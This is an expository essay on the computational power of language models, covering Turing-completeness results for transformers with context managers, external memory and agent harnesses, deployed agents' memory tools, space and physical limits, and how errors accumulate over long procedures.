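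A fixed model with a fixed context window is no more powerful than a finite automaton. Everything it retains from the input it has already read must fit in the window. A Turing machine can imitate it by reading the input once from left to right, using a fixed number of tape squares to store the window and work out each new token. That number doesn't depend on the length of the input, and a machine with constant space can recognize only regular languages, which are the sets of strings that finite automata can recognize. The model therefore can't recognize palindromes or check written additions of arbitrary length. Letting it choose among several next tokens doesn't change this.

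These limits may matter only for very long inputs. A window of 100,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 1.7 million bits, about ten times the capacity of the Manchester computer that Turing described in 1950. Counting open brackets uses very little of this memory, but recognizing palindromes requires remembering the whole first half of the string. The system must therefore misjudge some strings whose halves have more than 1.7 million random bits.

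Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries avoid this limit because they get longer along with the Turing machine's tape, and so does the window.

### Adding one token to the far end

A different manager treats the stored text as a queue. The model reads the first N tokens, and the manager adds the model's new token to the end of the text and removes the first token. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) introduced this procedure in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* and acknowledge that it may look peculiar. A language model learns to predict the token right after the ones it has read, but here the manager may place its output a million tokens later.

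Each step removes one token and adds one, so the text never gets longer. A Turing machine can therefore imitate the system on an input of n tokens with about n squares of tape, plus a fixed number to work out each token. Cui and colleagues prove the converse, that such a system can solve every problem a Turing machine can solve in linear space, even if the window holds only two tokens. Schuurmans and colleagues had shown that a list of rules for turning two symbols into one can imitate any Turing machine limited to linear space, and Cui and colleagues complete the proof by showing that some transformer can carry out any such list.

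So a model with a window of two tokens can recognize palindromes of any length. Li and Wang wrote that the window must be at least as long as the input, because otherwise the transformer can't access all of it. That is true if the window is the only memory, but here the manager brings each part of the text into the window in turn. Both constructions use a queue, but Li and Wang's is inside the window and this one is outside it.

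The text can hold more information than the input did, because the model can use a larger vocabulary than the input used. If the input consists of 1,000 binary digits, one per token, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the text has room for about 16,600 bits. A user could also add blank tokens to the input, but would have to know in advance how many the computation needs.

### Moving a mark around a circle

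The procedure closely resembles a Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. A Lag system is a finite list of rules, each of which gives an output for a particular block of N symbols. At each step, the system finds the rule for the first N symbols of its text, adds the output to the end and deletes the first symbol.

The queue machines described earlier have a finite control that keeps its state from one step to the next. A Lag system has no such control, and a model in this loop has no access to its last output, because it reads the front of the text and its last output is at the back. So the text has to record the Turing machine's state and head position, as marks attached to the symbols.

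Suppose the text is a b c d, with a mark on c, and the mark should move one place to the left. One kind of rule is enough. The model reads two symbols and writes the first one again, marked if the second is marked and unmarked otherwise.

| Step | Text | Model reads | Model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c* d | a b | a |
| 2 | b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| 3 | c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| Result | d a b* c | | |

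The symbols are still in the same order around the circle, and the mark is now on b.

Moving the mark to the right is much harder. Each symbol's new version depends only on that symbol and the one to its right, so a mark can only travel left. Schuurmans and colleagues get it to the right-hand neighbour by sending it left around the text. One mark stays at the starting point, a second circles the text quickly, and a third moves one place for each circuit of the second. The move is complete when the third mark is immediately to the right of the starting point, where the update at the starting point can detect it. For n symbols this takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps. With 1,000 symbols, a move to the left takes 999 steps and a move to the right takes about 998 million.

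### A second token when the tape runs out

All these rules add one symbol per step, so the text can't grow. If the model can also add two, the text gets one symbol longer whenever it does, and the Turing machine gets another square of tape. This change is enough to make a machine with linear space Turing-complete. The model ends its output with a stop token to signal whether it is adding one symbol or two, and the manager then discards the token. Language models already use a stop token to end a reply.

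*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) applies the method to a small universal Turing machine by Turlough Neary and Damien Woods. The machine has 15 states and two symbols, so its table has at most 30 entries. The Lag system that simulates it has 249 symbols and 1,857 rules, only 14 of which add two symbols.

Each rule depends on just two symbols, so testing 1,857 cases covers computations of any length. Lewandowski and colleagues ran this test on Llama 4, a language model from Meta that anyone can download. They represented each symbol by a pair of tokens and put all the rules in the prompt. An automated search improved the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model had got wrong. They also turned off all randomness, so that the same input always gave the same output. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all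 1,857 rules correctly. Schuurmans and colleagues had reported the same result in 2024 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using an earlier version of the system with 2,027 rules.

With the same prompt and window, Llama 4 can therefore run any program in this loop, as long as the computer can store the growing text.

### Would a lookup table do as well?

A lookup table with 1,857 entries would pass the same test. The prompt already contains the table, so the model only has to find the right line. Schuurmans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic model in this loop, some finite list of rules produces the same outputs. Unlike the earlier table of bracket strings, this list doesn't have to grow with the inputs. The context manager supplies both the growing memory and the repetition.

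Lewandowski and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using networks with fixed random weights instead of a trained model. They trained only a codebook, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers for the network to read and turns the network's output back into a symbol. They tried three designs, including an attention network and a recurrent network, from 30 random starting points. When each list had 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that made the network follow all 1,857 rules.

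The codebook may hold much of the information needed to carry out the rules. Specifying the outputs of 1,857 rules takes about 15,000 bits, and the codebook has more than enough room for that, since its 249 lists of 64 numbers contain almost 16,000 numbers of many bits each. But the codebook handles each symbol separately, so the random network still has to combine two symbols into a result. Apparently almost any large enough network can do this.

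Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model more "programmable" (people can get it to do what they want by describing it in ordinary language) but doesn't make it universal. This seems right. Following a long list of arbitrary rules without a mistake is also an achievement for a trained model, even if a short program could do it.

Lewandowski and colleagues also argue that when a language model fails at planning or logic, the failure can't be due to an inherent computational limit, because some prompt would produce the right behaviour. This goes beyond what the test supports. The theorem applies to a model whose output goes to the far end of a stored text. In an ordinary conversation, the output directly follows the prompt, and old text eventually drops out of the window. A prompt that makes the model simulate a Turing machine may also be impractical if one move of the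 head takes 998 million steps. They acknowledge that computational complexity limits what people can get from a model in practice.

### Does a transformer have a maximum window?

Cui and colleagues credit Akhlaghpour's blog post *Are Transformers Turing-Complete?* (2023) as the main motivation for their paper. Akhlaghpour examined sixteen papers and judged that five wrongly claimed Turing completeness for their models. Eight described Turing-complete models that resembled transformers but differed from them in critical ways, and three did not claim Turing completeness but were easy to misread. Some papers fell into more than one group. Akhlaghpour concluded in October 2024 that nobody had proved the ordinary transformer Turing-complete without changing its essential properties.

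The first version of the post went further and claimed that a finite automaton could simulate any transformer. Akhlaghpour later withdrew the claim because it assumed that each transformer has a maximum window. The weights determine how the model compares any two tokens, however many tokens there are, so the same weights can process a text of any length. Akhlaghpour also sees no fixed maximum for precision, since a user who needs more digits can switch to a larger number format or store each number as a fraction.

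Cui and colleagues can reply that a trained model has a maximum window and a number format that its users have to work within. Akhlaghpour accepts that a transformer may perform badly beyond a certain length but treats this as a separate issue to do with training.

The transformer architecture sets no maximum context window, but a particular trained model may still have a practical one. A longer window is useful as blank memory only if the model keeps following the same procedure when it has more text to read. A theorist can set the weights by hand so that it does, but training may not produce such weights, as Delétang and colleagues found when they tested transformers on strings longer than those used in training.

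### Fixed precision and unlimited text

A transformer with fixed precision can't solve every problem, even if it can read all its text, however long. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* for problems they call non-converging. In such a problem, part of the input can repeat any number of times, and each number of repetitions has a different answer. Arithmetic is an example, since 1 + 1, 1 + 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. The limit holds even if the transformer writes out intermediate steps.

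The proof compares two long sums that differ only in how many times "+ 1" occurs.

1. The transformer uses rotary position codes, a common type that represents the distance between two tokens by a set of angles. With q decimal places there are only finitely many angles, so the codes start again after some number of positions, C. The longer sum has exactly C more copies of "+ 1" than the shorter one.
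2. If the sums are long enough, each extra token in the longer one matches more than 10^(2q) tokens in the shorter one, with the same content and the same position code.
3. Softmax attention turns each token's score into a number that is zero or positive, then divides it by the total. If the numbers for the extra tokens round to zero, these tokens have no effect. Otherwise at least one of them has more than 10^(2q) matches, each worth at least 10^(−q). The total then exceeds 10^q, the largest number the format allows, and counts as infinite. Dividing by it gives every token a weight of zero, in both sums.
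4. In either case, attention produces the same result for both sums. This is true in every layer and for every token that the model then writes, so both sums get the same answer, and at least one answer is wrong.

This proof uses extremely long inputs. With four decimal places, the position codes can take about 63,000 positions to repeat, and the proof may then need about six trillion copies of "+ 1" for each layer. It also relies on a particular rule for totals that are too large, so hardware with a different rule would need a separate proof. But Pérez and colleagues found a similar limit for their transformer when its precision was fixed.

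### Small changes in a long text

Rounding isn't the only obstacle. Qiao and colleagues also consider transformers with unlimited precision and ask how much the output can change if one token of the input changes, other than the last. For a text of n tokens and a model with L layers, they prove that the scores for the next token change by at most

c × (ln n)^(L − 1) / n,

where c depends on the model but not on the text. Softmax attention gives each token a weight of at most about 1/n, so one token's influence shrinks as the text gets longer. Each further layer can add a factor of ln n, because the change also reaches the last position through the tokens in between. With two layers, the bound for a million tokens is 500 times smaller than the bound for 1,000.

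In arithmetic, changing one digit can change the answer, so the right token's lead over the others must shrink as the text gets longer. If the lead has to stay above some fixed amount, the model can't do arithmetic at every length. The lead matters when a program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, because a small lead then causes frequent mistakes.

A program that always picks the top token can do so however small that token's lead is. For this case, Qiao and colleagues prove that the probability that a trained model is right at every length is zero, if training can produce a continuous range of weights and the model has only a limited number of acceptable ways to write out its working. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision could be Turing-complete without such conditions. Jiang and colleagues' softmax transformer doesn't contradict these theorems,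 because its weights are set by hand and its precision grows with the computation, which lets it act on smaller and smaller differences.

The bound is weak for deep models. With 50 layers, (ln n)^49 / n keeps rising until n reaches about 2 × 10^21 tokens, so the bound gives no reason to expect mistakes on any text that people could supply. Qiao and colleagues point out that it doesn't apply to models with fixed precision. When numbers have a smallest possible difference, extra layers can amplify a small lead into a large one.

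### What grows in each result

Like Qiao and colleagues, Li and Wang keep the weights and precision fixed, yet their transformers can imitate any Turing machine. The two results are compatible because Qiao and colleagues use the same position codes for texts of every length, while someone has to adjust Li and Wang's codes whenever the window gets longer. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) reports that transformers with a sliding window remain Turing-complete without position codes. But it also starts from a queue as long as the Turing machine's tape, so the memory still has to grow.

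| Result | What grows | What the system can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, summaries of limited length | nothing that the system can reuse as memory | at most what a finite automaton can |
| Cui and colleagues, one token per step | the stored text, but only with the length of the input | everything possible in linear space |
| Lewandowski and colleagues, one or two tokens per step | the stored text, during the computation | everything a Turing machine can |
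| Li and Wang | the window, with new position codes for each length | everything that fits on a tape as long as the window |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | the window, the summaries and, slowly, the network | everything that fits on the tape the network allows for |
| Qiao and colleagues, fixed precision | the text that the model can read | not arithmetic at every length |

A chat program that drops the oldest text belongs in the first row, because its next token depends only on the last N tokens. The coding tools that summarize old conversations would belong there too if summaries were their only memory, but they can also save text in files and read it later.

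## Giving a language model files and tools

A language model with a fixed context window can gain memory by writing text to storage outside the window and reading it back. The storage can grow while the weights, precision and window stay the same, but some program has to move text between the storage and the window. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness and defines an agent as a model plus its harness. The harness builds each prompt, runs the tool calls in the model's output, and keeps calling the model until the task is finished.

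### A dictionary as the tape

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used an existing language model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, as the finite control of a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Lewandowski and colleagues later ran the same machine on Llama 4.

The memory is a dictionary, which pairs names with stored text. The entry "42" holds the symbol on square 42 of the tape, and the entry "i" holds the position of the head. Each of the 15 states has an entry containing a prompt, and the entry "op" holds the prompt to send next. Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is on square 42, which holds a 0. The next cycle has three steps:

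1. The harness takes the prompt for state A from "op" and inserts the symbol from square 42.
2. The model replies with three instructions: write 0 on the current square, raise i by one, and put the prompt for state B in "op".
3. The harness carries out these instructions, which puts the head on square 43 and makes B the current state.

The loop ends when "op" contains the word "halt".

Each prompt starts with worked examples of this notation. It then gives the instructions for a 0 and, if they differ, for a 1, so the model only has to choose the right ones and repeat them. One state does the same thing for both symbols, which leaves 29 cases. Schuurmans turned off randomness, tested all 29 and got the right reply every time. The prompts don't get longer as the tape grows, so these 29 cases cover computations of any length.

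Cui and colleagues call this experimental evidence and say it doesn't explain how a transformer carries out the steps. But the tests are enough for this model if the same prompt always gets the same reply, though they don't guarantee anything about other models. Schuurmans found the behaviour brittle, and some of the other models he tried failed. Even Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably follow "if, then, otherwise" instructions, so the prompts use only "if, then".

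Schuurmans also restricted the harness so that it wouldn't do the computing itself. The harness finds names and instructions by matching fixed patterns, which a finite automaton can do. But it also has to store the head's position, which can have any number of digits, and the dictionary has to find the matching entry. The model never receives the position and only outputs an instruction to move one square left or right, as the control of a Turing machine does.

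### An agent made of two transformers

Qiao and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic at every length, but they also proved that agents made of such transformers are Turing-complete. Their agent's memory holds one string of any length. A decision transformer reads the memory and determines whether to continue, and an execution transformer carries out one step. Four simple tools check for the stop signal, copy part of the memory to the execution transformer, write its result back to the memory, and extract the final answer.

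To imitate a Turing machine, the agent stores the tape with the current state written just before the square under the head. In an earlier example, the bracket checker was in the state "match" on the second square of ((X). The memory would then contain ( [match] ( X ), and the agent would go through the following cycle:

1. The decision transformer checks the memory for the halting state. It doesn't find it, so it outputs a pattern that marks where a state begins and ends.
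2. A tool uses this pattern to find the current state and copies it together with the symbols on either side, giving ( [match] (.
3. The execution transformer applies the checker's rule, which is to write X, move right and go to "seek". It outputs ( X [seek].
4. Another tool puts this output in place of the copied piece and adds a blank at each end of the memory, which now contains ( X [seek] X ) between two blanks.

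If the Turing machine takes t steps, the agent needs at most t + 1 cycles. Both transformers have a fixed number of layers. Their width grows in proportion to the number of states times the number of symbols, because the table of rules has to fit into the weights. Their precision grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The number of layers, width and precision don't depend on the length of the input or the computation. The tools are the same for every Turing machine and run in time proportional to the length of the text. A single transformer can do both jobs if an extra symbol in the prompt indicates which one.

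The construction wastes memory because it adds two blanks in every cycle, whether or not the head needs them. A million steps on 1,000 squares of tape would add two million blanks. Another important difference from a deployed model is that the decision transformer reads the entire memory, so its window has to grow. This seems easy to fix, since the short piece that the execution transformer reads already includes the state. The decision transformer could read that piece instead, and both could then have a fixed window.

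### Arithmetic one operation at a time

Qiao and colleagues also tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions, 100 at each of 13 lengths from 1 to 30 operators. A model working alone received the whole expression and had to answer in one reply of at most 1,024 tokens, including any intermediate steps. A model working as an agent used one call to choose the next operation and another to carry it out, with up to 512 tokens for each call.

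For 15/5 + 19/3, the agent first replaced 15/5 with 3, then turned 19/3 into a single fraction, and then added the two to get 28/3. The tools only copied and replaced text. They didn't calculate, choose operations or check answers.

At 30 operators, working as an agent raised accuracy by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. The table gives GLM4.5-air's results over all lengths.

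| GLM4.5-air | Alone | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.92% | 83.38% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Replies cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

Of the agent's 126 mathematical errors, 60 came from doing operations in the wrong order and 66 from the arithmetic itself.

On short expressions, the agents did little better than the models alone and sometimes did worse. A model can keep track of a few operations in one reply, so there is little to improve. But an agent needs six calls for three operators, and one wrong or badly formatted reply can make the final answer wrong.

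The comparison somewhat favors the agent. With 30 operators, it makes 60 calls and can write up to 30,720 tokens, 30 times as many as the model alone. GLM4.5-air seldom reached its token limit when working alone, but a higher limit might still have helped it work more carefully. The experiment supports the conclusion that these models calculate more reliably when they handle one operation at a time and store the result outside the model. It doesn't test expanding memory, since the expression generally gets shorter with each operation and would fit easily in the context window anyway.

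### Learning what to bring into the window

A Turing machine's rules determine which square it reads next. An agent with thousands of pages of notes has no such rule, so something has to choose which pages to put in the context window. *Neural Paging* (Chen and Liu, 2026) proposes a small separate network called a page controller. It divides text into blocks of equal length and decides which blocks to keep in the window, which to remove and which to fetch before the model needs them. An operating system does something similar when it moves data between disk and memory.

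If the controller knew all future requests, and its choices didn't affect them, the best block to remove would be the one whose next use is furthest away. Real controllers have to guess which block that is. Chen and Liu simulated 5,000 requests for 64 blocks, using a window that held eight. The most popular blocks changed every 500 requests.

| Block to remove | Requests for a block not in the window |
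|---|---|
| The one whose next use is furthest away | 12.1% |
| The least recently used | 22.6% |
| One chosen at random | 28.0% |
| The least often used | 57.7% |

The last rule did badly because it kept blocks that had been popular earlier. Chen and Liu think the gap between the first two rows means a trained controller could improve on simple rules. But they didn't train one, and their simulation didn't include a language model.

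The blocks in the window also affect what the model writes, and therefore which blocks it needs next. Chen and Liu prove a limit on how many extra misses this can cause, but it is too loose to be useful here. For a window of eight blocks, the limit exceeds the total number of requests once about 1.2% of them change.

### Which part deserves the credit?

A harness that can run Python makes any system Turing-complete. We therefore learn little about the model from a proof that an agent is universal until we know which part of the agent stores the data, which carries out the steps and which chooses the procedure.

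| System | What stores the data | What carries out the steps | Who or what chooses the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuurmans's loop | the dictionary | the model selects the instructions, and the harness carries them out | the person who wrote the prompts |
| Qiao and colleagues' theorem | the stored string | the execution transformer, with tools to copy and replace text | whoever set the weights |
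| Qiao and colleagues' experiment | the stored expression | the model | the researchers set up the loop, and the model picks each operation |
| A model that writes and runs a Python program | the computer's memory | Python | the model |

One way to find which part of a system provides a capability is to replace a part with something simpler. As in the Llama 4 test, a lookup table could replace the language model in Schuurmans's loop, and this table would need only 29 entries. Replacing the expandable dictionary with one of fixed size, and limiting the size of i, would make the system a finite automaton. The unlimited memory therefore comes entirely from outside the model.

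If the model can run Python, it matters even less for universality, because it could reply to every request with the same program, a simulator of a universal Turing machine that takes its instructions from the input. But that program would be useless to someone who describes a problem in English. A good language model can turn the description into a suitable program, and Turing completeness doesn't measure that ability.

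The number of tool calls also helps show how much of the computation the model does itself. *To Infinity and Beyond* distinguishes agents limited to one command from agents that can issue as many as they need. If the command runs a program, one call may be enough for the whole computation, and the model can have a small fixed memory. If each command only reads or writes one symbol or moves one square, a long computation needs many calls, and the model takes part in every step.

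### How deployed agents keep notes

According to Anthropic's documentation page *Memory tool*, Claude models can view, create, edit, rename and delete files in a directory called /memories. Claude only requests these operations. The developer's application carries them out and returns the results, so the developer controls how much storage is available.

When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt that tells Claude to check the directory first, record its progress, and assume that it could lose the contents of its window at any moment. For software projects that take many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session create a progress log and a checklist of features. Each later session starts by reading these files and updates the log before it ends. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares such records to checkpoints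 that an agent can resume from.

The harness also clears space in the window. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude can write the kind of summary described earlier when the developer asks or when the conversation reaches a set length. OpenAI offers a similar feature. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another method, which uses rules to remove old tool results, such as the contents of files that the model read much earlier. Anthropic recommends using memory files alongside summaries to keep information that a summary might leave out.

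Some agents also carry notes from one session to the next. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each session of the coding tool Claude Code begins with a fresh context window, and that knowledge carries over through instructions written by people and notes written by Claude. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes how several agents can share the same files, with a log that shows which agent and session each memory came from.

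OpenAI's coding tool Codex can create memory files from earlier conversations and add them to later sessions. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex creates these files in the background, after a conversation has been idle for some time. They can preserve a user's preferences, but Codex creates them too late to store the next symbol of a calculation in progress. For that, an agent needs files it can change while it works.

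Even then, the way a developer manages the files can stop them from working as a tape. Anthropic advises developers to limit file sizes and delete files that have gone unopened for a long time. This is sensible for a customer service agent, but a Turing machine may return to a square after a billion steps and must find the same symbol there.

### Effects on long tasks

Better memory management can improve results considerably without changing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* (September 2025) reports an internal test in which agents carried out complex searches. Clearing old tool results improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. The memory tool therefore added only about 8% to the performance achieved by clearing alone. In another test, with 100 rounds of web searches, clearing old results reduced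 token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overfilled the context window.

The effect is larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The table gives two results for the same model, both from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| What GPT-6 Astra carried forward | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes that it chose to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
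| Its earlier reasoning, with compaction of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping the model's reasoning and compacting long conversations tripled its score on the public games and cut the number of tokens it wrote to a sixth. In these games, a model's notes were a poor substitute for its earlier reasoning, perhaps because a player who doesn't yet know the rules can't tell which details will matter later.

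The timing of storage and retrieval may matter too. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) tested a separate component that determines when an agent should store and retrieve information. At every stage of long tasks, one version had the highest success rate of the four systems compared. Removing either of the agents' two layers of memory increased the number of tokens they used for storage and retrieval.

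All these tests involve limited tasks, so they measure how well agents use extra memory and can't show that the memory is unlimited.

### File names and the addressing problem

A file name is an address, so files bring back the problem that a finite control can't name an unlimited number of places. A model with a fixed window can read and write names only up to some length, so it can tell only a limited number of files apart by name. In practice this limit is high, since names of ten characters, each a letter or a digit, are enough for about 4 × 10^15 files. The model would have trouble much sooner if it had to read a list of the files. At ten tokens per line, a list of a million files takes ten million tokens.

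A single file has the same problem, because the model has to specify a place within it. In Anthropic's specification, the memory tool identifies lines by number and returns an error for a file with more than 999,999 lines. The model can also edit a file by quoting the text to be replaced, but the tool rejects the edit if that text appears more than once, as any short passage soon does on a tape of 0s and 1s.

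Searching by meaning doesn't help either, for the same reason that searching by content fails in a differentiable neural computer with unlimited memory. Chen and Liu's proof that agents with external memory are universal therefore assumes that the harness can fetch a block by its exact address, which they distinguish from approximate search by meaning. The proof stores each block's address inside the block, but addresses get longer as the tape grows, so a block of fixed size eventually has no room for its own address.

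A good index still helps with ordinary tasks. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that store their observations and procedures in files. Replacing the index with a text search through a chronological log lowered the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

A model can avoid long addresses by moving through the file system one directory at a time. Suppose every directory contains a file called "symbol" and may contain another directory called "next". The model can read or change the symbol, enter "next" to move right, or go back to the enclosing directory to move left. If "next" doesn't exist yet, the model creates it with a blank symbol inside. The directories form a tape with a fixed left-hand end, which is enough for any Turing machine, and the commands don't get longer as the tape grows.

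This works only if something outside the model keeps track of the current directory, as a command-line session does. The memory tool instead requires the full path for each operation. The path to square 1,000 would contain "next" about 1,000 times, and the path to a distant enough square would not fit in the window.

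## What limited memory, time and reliability rule out

Any system's memory is finite, whether it uses neurons, paper or nested directories. If storage has a fixed limit, a program can in principle determine whether any given computation within that limit will halt, and there are some problems the system can never solve. In practice, lack of time or accumulated errors usually stop a computation before it runs out of memory.

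### Halting with bounded memory

β-redex argued in the LessWrong debate that a deterministic machine with b bits of memory and no further input must halt or start repeating itself within 2^b steps. A second computer can determine which by simulating the machine and counting its steps. The counter takes about b bits, so the test needs roughly twice the machine's memory.

This works well for very small machines. The machine with 10 states and 20 scratch squares from the first section has about 210 million conditions, so a computer that simulates a billion steps per second needs at most a quarter of a second. But 300 bits have 2 × 10^90 configurations. Figures in Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* imply that the observable universe has about 10^80 protons and neutrons, 20 billion times fewer than the number of configurations. The same computer might have to run for 6 × 10^73 years.

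People can sometimes avoid the wait by reasoning about the rules. They can tell without running it that a program that counts from 0 to 2^300 and then stops will halt if it has enough memory. But the counting argument provides no such shortcut for other programs. Someone who wants to know whether a program on a laptop will halt has to study its rules, much as they would for a Turing machine, and may not find the answer.

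### More memory solves more problems

The space hierarchy theorem compares two limits, f(n) and g(n), on the number of squares a Turing machine may use for an input of length n. If f grows faster than g, there is a problem that some machine can solve within about f(n) squares but no machine can solve within g(n). For example, n² squares are enough for some problems that no machine with a linear bound can solve. (The theorem assumes that a machine can work out f(n) without using more than f(n) squares, which is true of ordinary formulas.)

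The proof constructs a machine D that disagrees with every machine that uses less space:

1. D's input is the program of some Turing machine M, followed by any number of filler symbols.
2. D marks off f(n) squares and simulates M inside them, giving M the same input that D received.
3. D counts M's steps. If the count exceeds the number of configurations that fit in the space, M is in a loop and D stops the simulation.
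4. If M answers "yes", D answers "no". Otherwise D answers "yes".

Suppose M stays within g(n) squares. With enough filler, f(n) is large enough for D to simulate M to the end and give the opposite answer. So no machine that stays within g(n) squares solves D's problem.

The theorem implies that a language model in the loop described earlier, which removes one token and adds one, can't solve every solvable problem, whatever its weights. It doesn't imply that machines can solve more problems with 2n squares than with n, because a machine with a larger alphabet can fit two symbols into each square.

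### How much memory a long computation needs

A computation of t steps can use at most about t squares on each tape, because a head reaches at most one new square per step. Williams (2025) proved in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* that another machine can reach the same answer using on the order of √(t log t) squares. For a trillion steps, this is about 6.3 million squares, ignoring constant factors. The best earlier bound for machines with several tapes, from 1975, was on the order of t/log t squares, or about 25 billion.

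The simulation divides the trillion steps into about 158,000 blocks of 6.3 million steps each. A head can move at most 6.3 million squares during one block, so each block's outcome depends on only a few stretches of tape and what earlier blocks left there. Those blocks depend on still earlier ones, so the dependencies form a branching tree up to 158,000 levels deep.

To find the outcome of the last block, the simulation recomputes earlier results instead of storing them all. Keeping a separate stretch of tape for each level of recomputation would take a trillion squares again. In 2024, James Cook and Ian Mertz found an algorithm that uses the same memory for every level, by adding new values to what is already there and subtracting them later. Each level needs only about 23 more bits, so the total is roughly 10 million bits.

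Saving memory this way takes an enormous amount of time, because the simulation recomputes the same blocks again and again. Even a tree that only doubled at each of 158,000 levels would have 2^158,000 branches. Williams also doesn't know how to extend the theorem to all computers that can jump directly to any memory address, although it works if the pattern of jumps is easy to calculate in advance. The memory bound, √(t log t), still grows with the running time t, so a fixed memory can't replace one that grows.

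### Physical ceilings

Physics also limits how much a device of a given size can store. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, says that a sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For 1.5 kilograms of matter in a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, about the size of a brain, this is 3 × 10^42 bits. The highest estimate of synaptic storage given earlier, 59 terabytes, is more than 10^27 times smaller. The bound therefore says little about real brains, but it does rule out a neuron whose activity has endlessly many usable digits.

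Lloyd also uses a limit on speed, under which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Lloyd estimates from this that the observable universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since it began. Its matter and energy can store about 10^90 bits, or perhaps 10^120 if gravity can store information too. A memory of only 400 bits has more than 10^120 configurations, so nothing in the observable universe could have gone through all of them. These estimates cover only the past, and in Lloyd's model the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age.

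An inefficient simulation can reach this ceiling even when the computation it imitates is short. Chung and Siegelmann's 54-neuron universal network may need on the order of T⁶ steps to imitate T steps of another machine. A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second completes 10²⁰ operations in less than two minutes, but imitating 10²⁰ steps could take the network about 10¹²⁰ steps.

### How errors add up

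Most computations go wrong long before they reach a physical limit. If each step is correct with probability p, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the probability that n steps are all correct is p^n. This probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 |
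| 99.9% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.9999% | 99.9% | 693,147 |

These numbers apply to people too. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers on paper takes a million single-digit multiplications. Someone who gets 99.9% of them right will make about 1,000 mistakes, and each of the 1,000 rows has at best a 37% chance of being correct.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to show why small improvements in accuracy matter. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks minor on a test of single steps, but it lets a system complete tasks ten times as long.

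Language models don't follow the formula closely. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that it fits their measurements poorly, because a model's errors on one task are related to each other. They propose instead that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate until they push the output past a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

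1 − e^(−1/(rc²)).

If r is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy were also 63% at length 100, it would be 80% at length 50 and 40% at length 200. The formula therefore predicts that accuracy stays very high up to a certain length and then falls quickly. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including arithmetic and list reversal. It usually fitted the results well, but it failed completely in one case.

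### Language models on long procedures

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

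Models did much better when they reasoned before answering. In a second test, reasoning models received many words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error in 10,000 steps. However, a sum doesn't have to be worked out in order, so the result may overstate how many steps the model could follow when each depends on the one before.

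Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because models imitate their own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into a conversation, models that answered directly, including those with more than 200 billion parameters, made more errors later. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering weren't affected.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, found a similar weakness in how a model keeps count. Qwen3-8B, answering without reasoning, processed 400 records in each of 20 runs and kept a written running count. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. When irrelevant text came before each record, it made counting errors in all 20 runs. In another experiment, Serval secretly raised one of the model's earlier counts by ten, and in every run the model continued from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct count came before each message,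 the model returned to the right number within two steps. A short, accurate record kept outside the model can therefore help even when everything still fits in the context window.

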